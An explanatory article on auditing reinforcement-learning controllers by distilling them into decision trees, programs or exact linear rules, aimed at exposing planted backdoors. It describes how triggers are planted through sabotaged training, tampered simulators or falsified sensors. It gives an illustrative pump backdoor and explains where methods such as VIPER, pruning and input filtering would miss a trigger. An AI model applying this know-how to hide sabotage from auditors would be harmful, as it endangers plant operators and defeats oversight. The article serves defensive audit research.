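# Distilling neural control policies into interpretable surrogates to expose hidden behavior

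## Learned controllers, hidden triggers and readable surrogates

Policy distillation trains a simple model to imitate a more complicated one that controls a machine. The complicated model, called the teacher, is usually a neural network, which turns sensor readings into commands using many thousands of numerical weights. The simple model, called the student or surrogate, is a decision tree, a set of linear rules or a short program. Engineers mostly want a surrogate because it takes little compute to run, or because they can read and question its logic. A readable copy might also help with security by exposing behavior that somebody has planted in the network and that appears only in rare states. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that distills a sabotaged controller into a tree and then checks whether the sabotage shows, so whether this would work is an open question, and the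 evidence has to come from related settings.

### How a simulator produces a controller

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that ran the heating system of a research factory. The plant has two units that burn gas for both heat and electricity, a boiler, and a heat store that the controller can charge or discharge. Every 180 seconds the network received a *state*, which listed the storage tank temperatures, heat demand, energy prices, and which units were on and for how long. It returned an *action*, one of three settings for each of four components, so there were 81 possible actions. The function from states to actions is called the *policy*, or *controller*.

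Nobody wrote this policy down. It came out of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a *reward* after each one, and shifts toward the actions that bring more reward over time. For the heating plant the reward was a weighted sum of penalties: the cost of gas, electricity and maintenance, plus charges for letting the water get too cool or switching units on too often. An action can pay off hours later (storing heat while electricity prices are favorable, say), so training aims at a discounted total,

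r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy acts almost at random at the start of training, so it cannot practice on a real boiler. It practices in a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and computes the next state. A *rollout* is a step-by-step record of one run of the policy through the simulator. In the heating project, each training run covered seven simulated days. After each batch of rollouts, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions with good consequences more likely, then repeats the process with a new batch. After training, the engineers freeze the weights and connect the network to the plant.

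The finished policy is therefore only as good as the simulator. In simulation, the learned heating controller cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to operate, compared with 8.8 for a conventional rule-based controller. In a three-day trial at the real plant, it cost 8.6 cents and the conventional controller 8.3. The water fell 3.5 degrees short of its target under the learned controller and 1.1 degrees short under the conventional one. The trial was brief and the starting conditions differed, but Lademann and colleagues attribute the gap largely to differences between the simulator and the plant. They had built the simulator in good faith and calibrated it on measurements from the site.

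### A pump with a hidden rule

A *backdoor*, or trojan, is behavior that someone plants in a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation. A common trigger would worsen the model's everyday performance and make its users suspicious. In a controller, the *trigger region* is the set of states in which the backdoor changes the action.

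An invented example makes this concrete. A pump drains a tank. The state consists of three readings, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the level h, the inflow q and the pressure p. The pump should run when h is above 0.6 and rest otherwise. Somebody has planted one more rule in the network that drives it, so that its behavior amounts to this program:

```
if h > 0.9 and 0.40 <= q <= 0.42 and 0.70 <= p <= 0.72:
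    stop the pump
else if h > 0.6:
    run the pump
else:
    stop the pump
```

The first rule stops the pump when the tank is nearly full, which is the worst time to stop it. The trigger is a combination of readings that are each normal on their own but would seldom occur together in ordinary operation.

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, planted such triggers in the controller of a simulated self-driving car meant to smooth out traffic jams. The trigger was a particular combination of the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, chosen to resemble genuine traffic, and a malicious driver nearby could partly bring it about. The car then either sped up and slowed down to recreate the jam or drove into the vehicle ahead. Without the trigger, the sabotaged controller lost at most 1% of its normal reward.

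Other triggers rely on a falsified sensor. *Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of backdoors in reinforcement learning, gives examples that amount to forcing one reading to a chosen value, such as reporting a hopping robot's body angle as 5. If the trigger lies outside the states that the plant can reach, someone looking for the backdoor will never see it in rollouts with unaltered sensor readings, whereas the tank's trigger could appear by chance.

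The tank is easier to investigate than a real case would be. It has three inputs rather than dozens, and its trigger region is a box with straight sides. A network that learned its backdoor from examples would probably have a trigger region with an irregular boundary.

### How a trigger gets in

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is for a supplier to train the network and hand it over already compromised. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an operator who does all the training in-house can also end up with a backdoor if the simulator has been tampered with. Earlier attacks had to read and rewrite the learner's rewards, which a simulator often cannot do because the user's own code computes them from the states it returns. In the new attack, the simulator does not alter the rewards directly. It occasionally presents a marked state and arranges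 what follows so that the attacker's chosen action earns the most reward there. As the training algorithm increases reward as usual, the network learns the backdoor along with the intended skill.

On three simulated robot tasks, the *attack success rate* (the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted) ranged from 92.4% to 98.5%. Ordinary reward was 6% lower than with cleanly trained networks on one task and somewhat higher on the other two. These figures are good evidence that training can plant the behavior reliably, but because the trigger was an artificial flag added to the state, they are weaker evidence about triggers made of everyday readings. Tests on physical robots with depth cameras come closer to real use. When the trigger was in view, a wheeled robot that normally got through an intersection safely instead accelerated into a collision, and another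 swung sharply left and dropped the ball it was carrying.

The work proves that, under a mild assumption about the task, any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator is also optimal for the original task. This is its most troubling result for an auditor, because a test that measures only the controller's performance cannot detect the hidden behavior unless the trigger happens to appear. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) extends the threat to learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict how a scene will change. It shows that a poisoned simulator can compromise a controller even when the controller's owner trains it entirely on clean data.

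*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner bodies, warns that attackers can manipulate models in industrial plants to get around safety measures, and that models nobody can explain are hard to audit. It urges operators to demand details from vendors about the AI in their products and where it came from. It also recommends a failsafe that returns the plant to conventional control. In the heating plant, the old rule-based controller did this whenever the storage temperature left its permitted range. A simple float switch could protect the tank in the same way, but the backdoor would remain in the network.

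### What an auditor may hold

How far an investigation can go depends on the auditor's access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, where auditors can only submit inputs and observe outputs, from white-box access to the weights and "outside-the-box" access to code, data and documentation. They conclude that black-box access alone allows far less scrutiny than the other two types. For a controller, four kinds of access matter in practice: the weights, the ability to query, a clean simulator, and the plant's operating logs.

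An auditor who has the network's weights can attempt an *exact conversion*, which rewrites the network as rules that give the same output for every input. The conversion isn't fitted to data, so the rules reproduce any backdoor even if the auditor has no examples that trigger it. It works only for certain kinds of network, and there may be far too many rules to read.

An auditor who can query the network but can't see its weights can still fit a tree to it, by presenting any states they choose and recording the network's actions. Each end point of the tree, or *leaf*, covers one region of states and gives one action or one linear formula. The hard part is choosing which states to query, because the tree can reflect only how the network acted in those states.

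A clean simulator helps with that choice because its rollouts supply the states that the plant would actually visit. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) fits trees using a simulator, the network's commands, and the network's estimates of how much each action is worth (or, failing those, the probability it gives each action). The commands alone are therefore not quite enough for this method. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) also uses a simulator and a network that can be queried, but searches for short programs instead. Its program for the accelerator of a simulated racing car used only two of the 29 available sensors, track position and engine speed, so a person can check it quickly.

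If the only simulator is the one that planted the backdoor, the attacker can influence which states the auditor sees. Rathbun and colleagues point out that existing defenses assume a baseline of clean data, which a hostile simulator removes. Their immediate advice is to use simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they admit that inspection can miss things.

Logs alone give an auditor the least to work with. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree from observed states and actions, without access to the underlying model, and then uses a language model to explain the tree's reasoning in plain words. But its fitting procedure draws fresh samples from the policy, which a closed log does not permit. A tree fitted only to a log summarizes what the controller has done so far. If the trigger never came up, the log does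 not show it, and without the network the auditor cannot test the tree on any other state.

### Why a readable copy might help

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) give the clearest statement of the hope that readable surrogates will expose hidden triggers in *BACKDOORL*, a paper on designing an attack. They wanted a game-playing policy that would lose on cue. They first wrote it as an explicit program that plays to lose if triggered and plays to win otherwise. They considered this version useless in practice because the branch would be easy to spot, so they trained a network to imitate it. Their threat model assumes that a user can recognize a malicious program by its structure but cannot find a backdoor in a network's weights. Distillation tries to reverse the imitation step by turning the network into a program with a visible branch. The assumption about what users can do is plausible, but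 it is not a measured result.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), which does not have an attacker in mind, reports compressing a network into a small tree of if-then rules with no loss of task success. It suggests that such trees would let human auditors verify exactly why a vehicle braked or swerved. This is true if the tree controls the vehicle, but if the network does, the tree explains the network's decisions only where the two agree.

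A surrogate and its network may agree less than one would expect. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that reroutes power on a simulated grid into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. This share is the tree's *fidelity*, and it always depends on the distribution of states used to measure it. Here the states came from a grid under stress, but fidelity is more often measured on the *operating distribution*, which is how often each state occurs when the system runs normally. The tree also controlled the grid better than the network, keeping it going for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. The tree relied mainly on switch positions, while the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were. For an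 auditor, a tree that outperforms the network by using different inputs is doubtful evidence of what the network would do. Dmitruka and Freivalds caution that a surrogate may agree with the network in aggregate and still fail on rare, safety-critical cases, and a backdoor is designed to be such a case.

When an auditor distills the pump controller, the first signal of hidden behavior may be an odd rule in the surrogate. A tree that copies the network perfectly needs six yes-or-no questions, while a tree without the hidden rule needs only one. One of its seven leaves stops the pump when the tank is nearly full and inflow and pressure fall within a narrow range of values. No engineer could give a physical reason for that leaf.

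The surrogate may instead lack the trigger rule. A tree that tests only whether h is above 0.6 shows no sign of the trigger, but at h = 0.95, q = 0.41 and p = 0.71 the tree runs the pump and the network stops it. This disagreement is the second signal. The states on which the surrogate and network choose different actions form the *disagreement region*, which for this tree is exactly the trigger region.

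In any triggered state, the surrogate either reproduces the sabotaged action or differs from the network, so in principle an auditor can find any trigger by reading the tree or comparing it with the network. In practice, if the tree omits the sabotaged action, the auditor has to query the network inside the trigger region to see the disagreement, and nothing in the tree shows where that region is. Both signals also raise false alarms. A fitted tree can contain an *artifact rule*, one that the network does not follow, though a few queries inside the suspicious leaf will usually expose it. Harmless disagreement is harder to rule out. If the tree puts its threshold at 0.61 where the network has 0.60, this unplanted error makes the two differ on a slab of states with 250 times the volume of the trigger region.

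## Fitting a tree or a program to a network's decisions

Once an auditor has a list of states and the network's action in each, an algorithm has to find a simple model that gives the same answers. For trees the usual algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees), which dates from 1984 and builds a tree from the top down. It tries thresholds on every reading, keeps the one that best separates the actions, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

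1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where pₖ is the share of the group's states that have action k. The impurity is 0 when all the states have the same action and 0.5 when two actions are equally common. CART stops splitting when the groups are pure or the tree has reached a size limit, and each leaf then gives the most common action among its examples.

Most of the methods below use CART unchanged. They differ in which states they include and how heavily they weight each one, and those two choices largely determine whether the tree can reproduce a rare rule in the network.

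### Copying the network on its own states

The simplest way to collect examples is to let the network run the simulated plant and record what it does, an approach called *behavior cloning*. It tends to produce a poor controller even when the copy looks accurate. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why. Suppose the student picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits. Sooner or later it makes a mistake, and the plant moves to a state that the teacher would not have let it reach. The examples do not cover that state, so another mistake is likely there, and the errors compound. If J is the expected total cost of a run of T steps, and each step costs at most 1, the guarantee is only

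J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which a first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps it can spoil. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 100, or one for every step of the run. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so a better proof cannot remove it from the general bound. In one experiment, a program learned to steer a kart by copying a human player on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were so similar that the program learned little from them about recovering from a mistake.

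Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In the first round the teacher drives and the student learns from the record. In each later round the latest student drives, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in every state along the way, and a new student learns from all the examples collected so far. The list therefore fills up with the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to, each with the right answer attached. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. The guarantee improves to

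J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error of the best available student on the states the students themselves visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

Compounding errors matter most to someone who wants to replace the network with the tree. They do no direct harm to an auditor who only wants to read the tree and never lets it run the plant. For such an auditor, DAgger provides a wider set of labeled states, including some that the network would not reach by itself. But as Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, the teacher may never encounter some of the added states, yet they still affect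 the tree. The added states are also limited to those that the student's mistakes happen to lead to, and there is no reason to expect a trigger among them.

### VIPER step by step

Bastani and colleagues adapted DAgger to trees in a method called VIPER. Their starting point is that mistakes differ in importance. A reinforcement learning system often has an estimate of Q(s, a), the total future reward if the controller takes action a in state s and the network makes every later decision. V(s) is the same total when the network makes the current decision as well. VIPER repeats five steps:

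1. Run the current controller in the simulator for a fixed number of rollouts. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Record the network's action in every state visited.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the whole collection, choosing each state with probability proportional to V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) of any action.
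5. Fit a tree to the new training set with CART.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

The fourth step is the new one: VIPER draws states in proportion to the gap between V and the lowest Q. When the tank's level is 0.3, running the pump needlessly wastes a little power, so V might be −10 and the lowest Q −10.1, a gap of 0.1. At a level of 0.95, stopping the pump risks a flood, so V might be −10 and the lowest Q −60, a gap of 50. VIPER therefore draws the second state 500 times as often as the first, and the tree uses more of its leaves on states where a wrong action would do serious harm.

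VIPER's weighting can miss sabotage. In the pump's trigger region, the network takes the worst action, so V(s) is the value of stopping the pump, −60, which is also the lowest Q. The gap between V(s) and the lowest Q is therefore zero, and VIPER never draws the state, even if the rollouts included it. This happens whenever the value estimates reflect the true consequences of each action and the sabotaged action is the worst one available. A network that learned its backdoor from a tampered simulator may also have learned false values that rate the sabotaged action best, in which case the state keeps a positive weight. The state also keeps a positive weight when the auditor has no value estimates. Bastani and colleagues then substitute the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action, which produces a large weight wherever some action's probability is close to zero. Nobody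 appears to have tested any of these cases on a backdoored controller. In all of them, the weighting cannot help with a state that the rollouts never visited.

### What VIPER's theorem bounds

The theory behind VIPER measures a student's mistake in state s by the reward it loses, V(s) − Q(s, student's action). Added up along the student's run, these losses equal the total reward lost. The reason is that Q is, on average, the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, so the intermediate values cancel:

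[V(s₀) − r₀ − V(s₁)] + [V(s₁) − r₁ − V(s₂)] + … = V(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁ + …)

The right-hand side is what the network would have earned from the starting state minus what the student did earn.

Theorem 2.2 in the paper builds on this identity. With J now standing for minus the expected total reward, it guarantees that at least one of the students produced over N rounds satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(network) + Tε_N + Õ(1)

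with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that N is of the order of T² log(1/δ) times the square of the largest possible gap. The term ε_N is the average weighted error of the best student of the permitted kind on all the states visited, and Õ(1) is a remainder that grows at most logarithmically. In words, if some tree of the permitted kind rarely goes wrong where going wrong is expensive, the method finds a student that earns almost as much as the network. The factor u from DAgger's guarantee has gone, because the weights already account for the cost of each mistake. Strictly, the theorem covers a version of the method for students with a convex loss function. Trees do not have one, and Bastani and colleagues describe VIPER itself as a heuristic based on that version.

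The inequality does not limit how often the student and network disagree, let alone guarantee that they agree in a given state. Theorem 2.3 illustrates this with a corridor of states. The network moves left until one step before the end, where it turns through a side door and earns a reward of T. A policy that always goes left differs from the network only at that step, but it misses the door and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right differs from the network at every step but one, yet it earns only slightly less than T at the other end, which makes it a much better copy by the measure that VIPER's theory uses.

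The inequality is even easier to satisfy for the pump. A tree without the trigger rule runs the pump in the one place where the network floods the room. The tree does better than the network there, so its lost reward is negative and it satisfies the bound by a wider margin than a perfect copy would.

### How small the trees can be

On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) that won every point, for the maximum score of 21. DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright, a tree with one question and two leaves achieved a perfect score. Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with several joints, required 9,757 nodes, and the tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189.

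The cart-pole tree has only one test, so it cannot represent a backdoor like the pump's, and its perfect score would hide the omission. The Pong tree has another limitation because its inputs are positions and speeds extracted from the screen image, while the network it copies uses the image itself. A trigger made of a few odd pixels would not appear in the tree's inputs.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. For five states in Pong, they calculated how far the tree's inputs could shift before its action changed, which took under 3 seconds per state. Reluplex, a tool that does the same for networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. In a simplified version of Pong, a similar check found a starting position from which the tree could lose.

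The weighting has not always produced a tenfold saving. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared the weighted and unweighted methods on the original Pong and found that trees of the same size from either method played about equally well. They suggest several possible reasons, including poor value estimates and a different way of limiting tree size. An auditor who omits the weighting may therefore lose little, and avoids the risk of discarding triggered states.

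VIPER's weighting treats every wrong action in a state as equally bad. Li and colleagues instead penalize each action by the reward it would lose, using only states that the network visited. In their tests, this method kept more reward than behavior cloning and followed the network more consistently. In the pump's trigger region, however, accurate values would make the penalty for running the pump negative, so the method would favor that safe action over the one the network takes. Their second version adds a fixed penalty α for any disagreement, which they introduced to keep small trees close to the network. For an audit, this is the useful part of the method because it counts agreement with the network regardless of reward.

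### Continuous actions

Many controllers choose a number, such as a valve position or a motor torque, instead of picking from a list. The simplest extension is a *regression tree*, in which each leaf gives the average of the network's outputs over its examples. The half-cheetah tree is a regression tree, and it approximates a smooth function with flat steps, which helps explain why it needs thousands of nodes. VIPER's weighting is also harder to apply, because it needs the lowest Q over a short list of actions. The 2024 method of Kohler and colleagues uses plain DAgger instead for such tasks.

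Putting a linear formula in each leaf, instead of a fixed action, lets the tree's output vary with the state within that leaf. Bastani and colleagues did this for cart-pole with a three-node tree, which earned the full reward. They trained it to imitate a classical controller computed from the equations of motion, because their network kept the pole up but never brought the system to rest. The linear leaves let them prove that the tree brings the cart and pole to rest from any state close enough to the target.

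Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, keep the linear formulas but drop the tree. Their surrogate is a set of center points, each with its own formula, and every state uses the formula of the nearest center. The algorithm begins with one center and fits its formula to recorded runs of the network. It then uses the network's own value estimates to score the surrogate's actions, picks out low-scoring states that are far from their center, groups them into clusters and places new centers there. For a car that must rock back and forth to escape a valley, one run produced just three formulas, where x is position and v is velocity:

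```
left slope:    force = -8.972x + 30.034v - 6.660
valley floor:  force = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567
right slope:   force = 1.000
```

A person can check these formulas by hand. On the valley floor at x = −0.573, a car at rest gets a force of −0.51, which pushes it left to gain height. If it is already moving right at 0.02, the force is +0.29 and speeds it up. Harder tasks need more formulas, around 56 for a lunar lander and 117 for a two-legged walker. When Deproost and colleagues placed the centers at random instead, the counts rose to 152 and 364. They concede that the borders between regions are hard to interpret, especially with more than two or three readings.

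The selection rule is an imperfect guide to disagreement, because a state can have a low value whatever the controller does. When a leaf uses an average or a fitted line instead of a vote, a rare rule also doesn't appear as a minority action that someone could count. One sabotaged output among 1,000 examples shifts the leaf's formula very slightly, and the leaf looks normal.

### Programs

Verma and colleagues found their racing controller in a space of programs far too large to search without guidance, so a person first writes a *sketch*, a template that fixes the program's general form. The racing sketch allowed a program to switch between several PID controllers, a standard type whose output combines the current error, its recent sum and its rate of change. The search had to find the switching conditions and the numerical parameters. It starts from a program that resembles the network,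 tries similar programs, and moves to the one whose outputs are closest to the network's on a stored set of inputs. Between rounds, it runs the current program in the simulator and adds the new states to the set, along with the network's outputs for them, much as DAgger does. The search ends when the program's reward stops improving.

Without either one of the sketch and the added states, 12 hours of searching failed to find a program that could complete a lap. With both, the program lapped the easier of two tracks in about 62 seconds, compared with 54 for the network, and the harder one in 159 seconds, compared with 110. It steered much more smoothly than the network and finished races on four unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed. Like the power-grid tree, the program does better in some respects because it behaves differently from the network.

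When two programs have lap times within a second of each other, the search returns the one with fewer if-statements. A branch that runs only on a rare combination of readings would hardly affect the lap time, so this rule would remove it even if the search had found it.

INTERPRETER, a method introduced by Kohler and colleagues in 2024, fits a tree to the network's decisions and then converts it into a Python program. The tree can compare two inputs as well as test each one alone, so a single test can check whether the ball is above the paddle, instead of a long series of thresholds on each position. The program is a set of nested if-statements with redundant branches merged. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games. They also matched it on two simulated robots, a half-cheetah and a swimmer, but could not control two others that have to stay upright.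 The code is short enough to edit by hand, and Kohler and colleagues used it to find and correct unwanted habits in game-playing policies.

Comparing pairs of readings multiplies the number of inputs, so INTERPRETER first discards readings that never change. In the submarine game Seaquest, this cuts the inputs from 172 to 54. The step is harmless if the aim is to play well, but a reading that stays constant in normal operation is a natural place for an attacker to put a trigger, and INTERPRETER would discard that reading before the fitting begins.

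### Where the field stands

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test so far. It distilled existing networks into about 40,000 small policies: linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees that combine readings, and small networks. DAgger gave better results than behavior cloning on both groups of tasks where the two were compared. The distilled policies almost always matched the original networks on classic exercises such as cart-pole, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games, and none solved Seaquest. No single type of model offered the best balance of reward and readability across tasks. For instance, a small network did best on the lunar lander and a tree did best on Pong.

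The evaluation scores each policy by its reward and, as stand-ins for readability, by its size and running time. It does not score agreement with the teacher, which is what an auditor would most want to know. Rewards and sizes are also what most other papers report:

| Task | Source | Size of surrogate | Surrogate's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
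| Half-cheetah | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Two-legged walker (Walker2d) | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Two-legged walker (BipedalWalker) | Deproost and colleagues | 117 formulas | 226 | 313 |
| Lunar lander | Deproost and colleagues | 56 formulas | 155 | 162 |

The second and third rows come from Ringer and Tokic (2026), *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. The two half-cheetah results are not a clean comparison because they had different teachers, but Ringer and Tokic also suspect that their limit of 1,024 leaves reduced the trees' performance on the harder tasks. Even a thousand leaves is more than most people would read, and the paper is mainly about pruning such trees. Its preferred method runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, and removes the least-used nodes first, accepting a cut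 only if the reward stays above a set minimum. On one version of the lunar lander, this reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 and lowered its reward by about an eighth.

The procedure is a very poor filter for backdoors because it tends to remove the leaves that would reveal them. If the trigger never comes up during the test runs, a leaf that covers a trigger region has a count of zero, so it is among the first to be removed, and removing it leaves the reward unchanged. If the trigger does come up, removing the leaf raises the reward, so the cut still passes the check. But the method records every accepted cut so that the simplification can be inspected, and an auditor could use that record to query the network in the regions the discarded leaves covered.

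Other recent methods build trees without a teacher network. *SPOT* (2025) optimizes a tree directly for reward. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) systematically searches all the small trees that a chosen set of thresholds allows, skipping those that would behave identically in the simulator. These methods may well produce better controllers than distillation, but because they don't use the network, their trees contain no information about what it would do.

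*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) is one of the few recent papers to report fidelity. Farooq and Iqbal used 100,000 examples to fit trees to networks that steer a team of simulated drones. With five drones, the trees matched the network's action in 97.9% of test states. This fell to 78.2% when the trees received only the drones' raw observations, without 50 hand-designed inputs such as the distance to the nearest target. Each tree had about 1,800 questions, so for audits Farooq and Iqbal recommend extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. These are short enough to read, but the auditor must know in advance which kind of harm to look for.

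They also tried to work out what 97.9% agreement guarantees. If the tree and network disagree in a fraction ε of states, and a run lasts H steps, the chance that something bad happens under the network is at most the chance under the tree plus Hε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, Hε is 4.2, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. In simulated flights, the original networks came within 0.6 percentage points of the trees' predictions on the safety measures Farooq and Iqbal compared. However, those flights started from random positions, and they state that their results do not cover starting positions chosen by an adversary. For the bound to be useful over 200 steps, ε would have to be well below 0.001, and only an exact conversion would reduce it to zero.

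## Converting a ReLU network exactly into a tree of linear rules

An exact conversion works from the network's weights, and it applies to networks whose neurons use a function called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. A ReLU neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

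The neuron is *active* when the sum is positive and *inactive* otherwise. Taking the maximum is the only step in the network other than adding and multiplying by fixed numbers, so for any fixed set of active neurons, the whole network is a linear formula.

### One formula for each pattern

Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The hidden neurons compute the sums

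z₁ = −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4
z₂ = 0.2x₁ + 2.0x₂ + 0.6
z₃ = 1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2

and the output is −2.0 max(0, z₁) − 2.4 max(0, z₂) + 1.2 max(0, z₃) + 1.4. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the three sums are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third neuron is active. The other two contribute nothing, and the output is

1.2z₃ + 1.4 = 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84 = 3.5

The same formula holds in every other state with this *activation pattern*, the list of which neurons are active. These are the states where z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 and z₃ > 0. Each inequality restricts the states to one side of a flat boundary, so the states form a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape with no dents.

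The same holds for deeper networks. Within one pattern of the first layer, the inputs to the second layer are linear formulas in the state, so the second layer's boundaries are also flat. They bend only where they cross a boundary of the first layer. The state space therefore divides into polyhedral *pieces*, each with one pattern and one linear formula. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and six hidden neurons. Six neurons allow 64 patterns, but only seven occur in this network, and those seven share three formulas.

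### The conversion algorithm

A controller that picks from a list of actions has one output per action and chooses the action with the largest output. A tiny network can illustrate the conversion algorithm for such controllers. It has two readings, x₀ and x₁, one hidden neuron and three actions. The neuron computes z = max(0, x₁), and the three outputs are 0.001, 0 and z. If actions tie for the largest output, the controller chooses the lowest-numbered of them.

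The algorithm begins with one node that contains every state. It checks the neurons layer by layer for one that is active in some of the node's states and inactive in others, and splits the node at that neuron's boundary. Here the neuron's sum is x₁, which can have either sign, so the first test is whether x₁ ≤ 0. The algorithm then treats the neuron's output as 0 where x₁ ≤ 0 and as x₁ elsewhere.

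When no neuron in a node is left undecided, every output is a linear formula in the readings. If different actions can still have the largest output in different parts of the node, the algorithm splits it where two of those outputs are equal. If only one action can win, the node becomes a leaf. For x₁ ≤ 0 the outputs are 0.001, 0 and 0, so action 1 wins everywhere. For x₁ > 0 they are 0.001, 0 and x₁, so action 1 wins up to x₁ = 0.001 and action 3 wins beyond it. The result has three leaves:

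```
if x1 <= 0:
    action 1
else if x1 <= 0.001:
    action 1
else:
    action 3
```

The tree clearly shows that the controller ignores x₀ and never takes action 2, which would be harder to see from the weights of a larger network. The tree's middle leaf is only a thousandth of a unit wide, and a tree fitted to examples would be unlikely to place a threshold that precisely.

Before each split, the algorithm checks that both sides contain at least one state. For instance, a neuron with the sum x₁ + 1 cannot be inactive where x₁ > 0, so it needs no test there. The check tests whether any point satisfies a list of linear inequalities. This is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem that solvers can solve quickly. Without this pruning, every neuron would double the number of branches, and a network with 32 neurons would produce more than four billion.

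The equivalence theorem states that the tree and the network choose the same action for every possible input, including states the plant could never reach. The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. The first layer's sums are linear formulas in the readings. If the formulas for one layer are correct, the tests along the path correctly determine whether each neuron outputs its formula or zero, so the formulas for the next layer are also correct. The theorem assumes that the layers are fully connected, that the neurons are ReLUs, and that both models handle ties the same way.

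Orfanos and Lelis prove a similar equivalence for networks that output a number, such as a motor torque. Each leaf of the tree holds a linear formula for that number. They call the tree *oblique* because each test compares a weighted sum of the readings with a threshold, which cuts the state space at an angle. CART's tests use only one reading at a time. Their method also handles leaky ReLU neurons, which output a small fraction of a negative sum instead of zero. Smooth functions such as tanh have no straight segments, so this kind of conversion can only be approximate for networks that use them.

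### How many leaves to expect

The number of leaves has an upper limit that follows from counting how many parts a set of flat cuts can make. In a space of d dimensions, n cuts produce at most

R(n) = 1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

parts, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n cuts. Three lines on a sheet of paper, for example, make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 parts. The first layer of a network makes one cut per neuron. Each later layer can then cut every existing part again, so the limits for the layers multiply. With K actions to choose from, the tree has at most

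R(n₁) × R(n₂) × … × 2^(K−1)

leaves, where n₁, n₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers. The last factor covers the comparisons between outputs and is generous, because each action wins on at most one connected part of a piece.

For large n, R(n) grows like n^d divided by d!, so with H hidden layers of equal width, the limit on the number of pieces grows like n^(dH). This is polynomial in the width, but the number of inputs, d, and the number of layers, H, are both in the exponent. Two layers of 32 neurons allow about 280,000 pieces with two inputs, 1.7 billion with four, and 226 trillion with eight.

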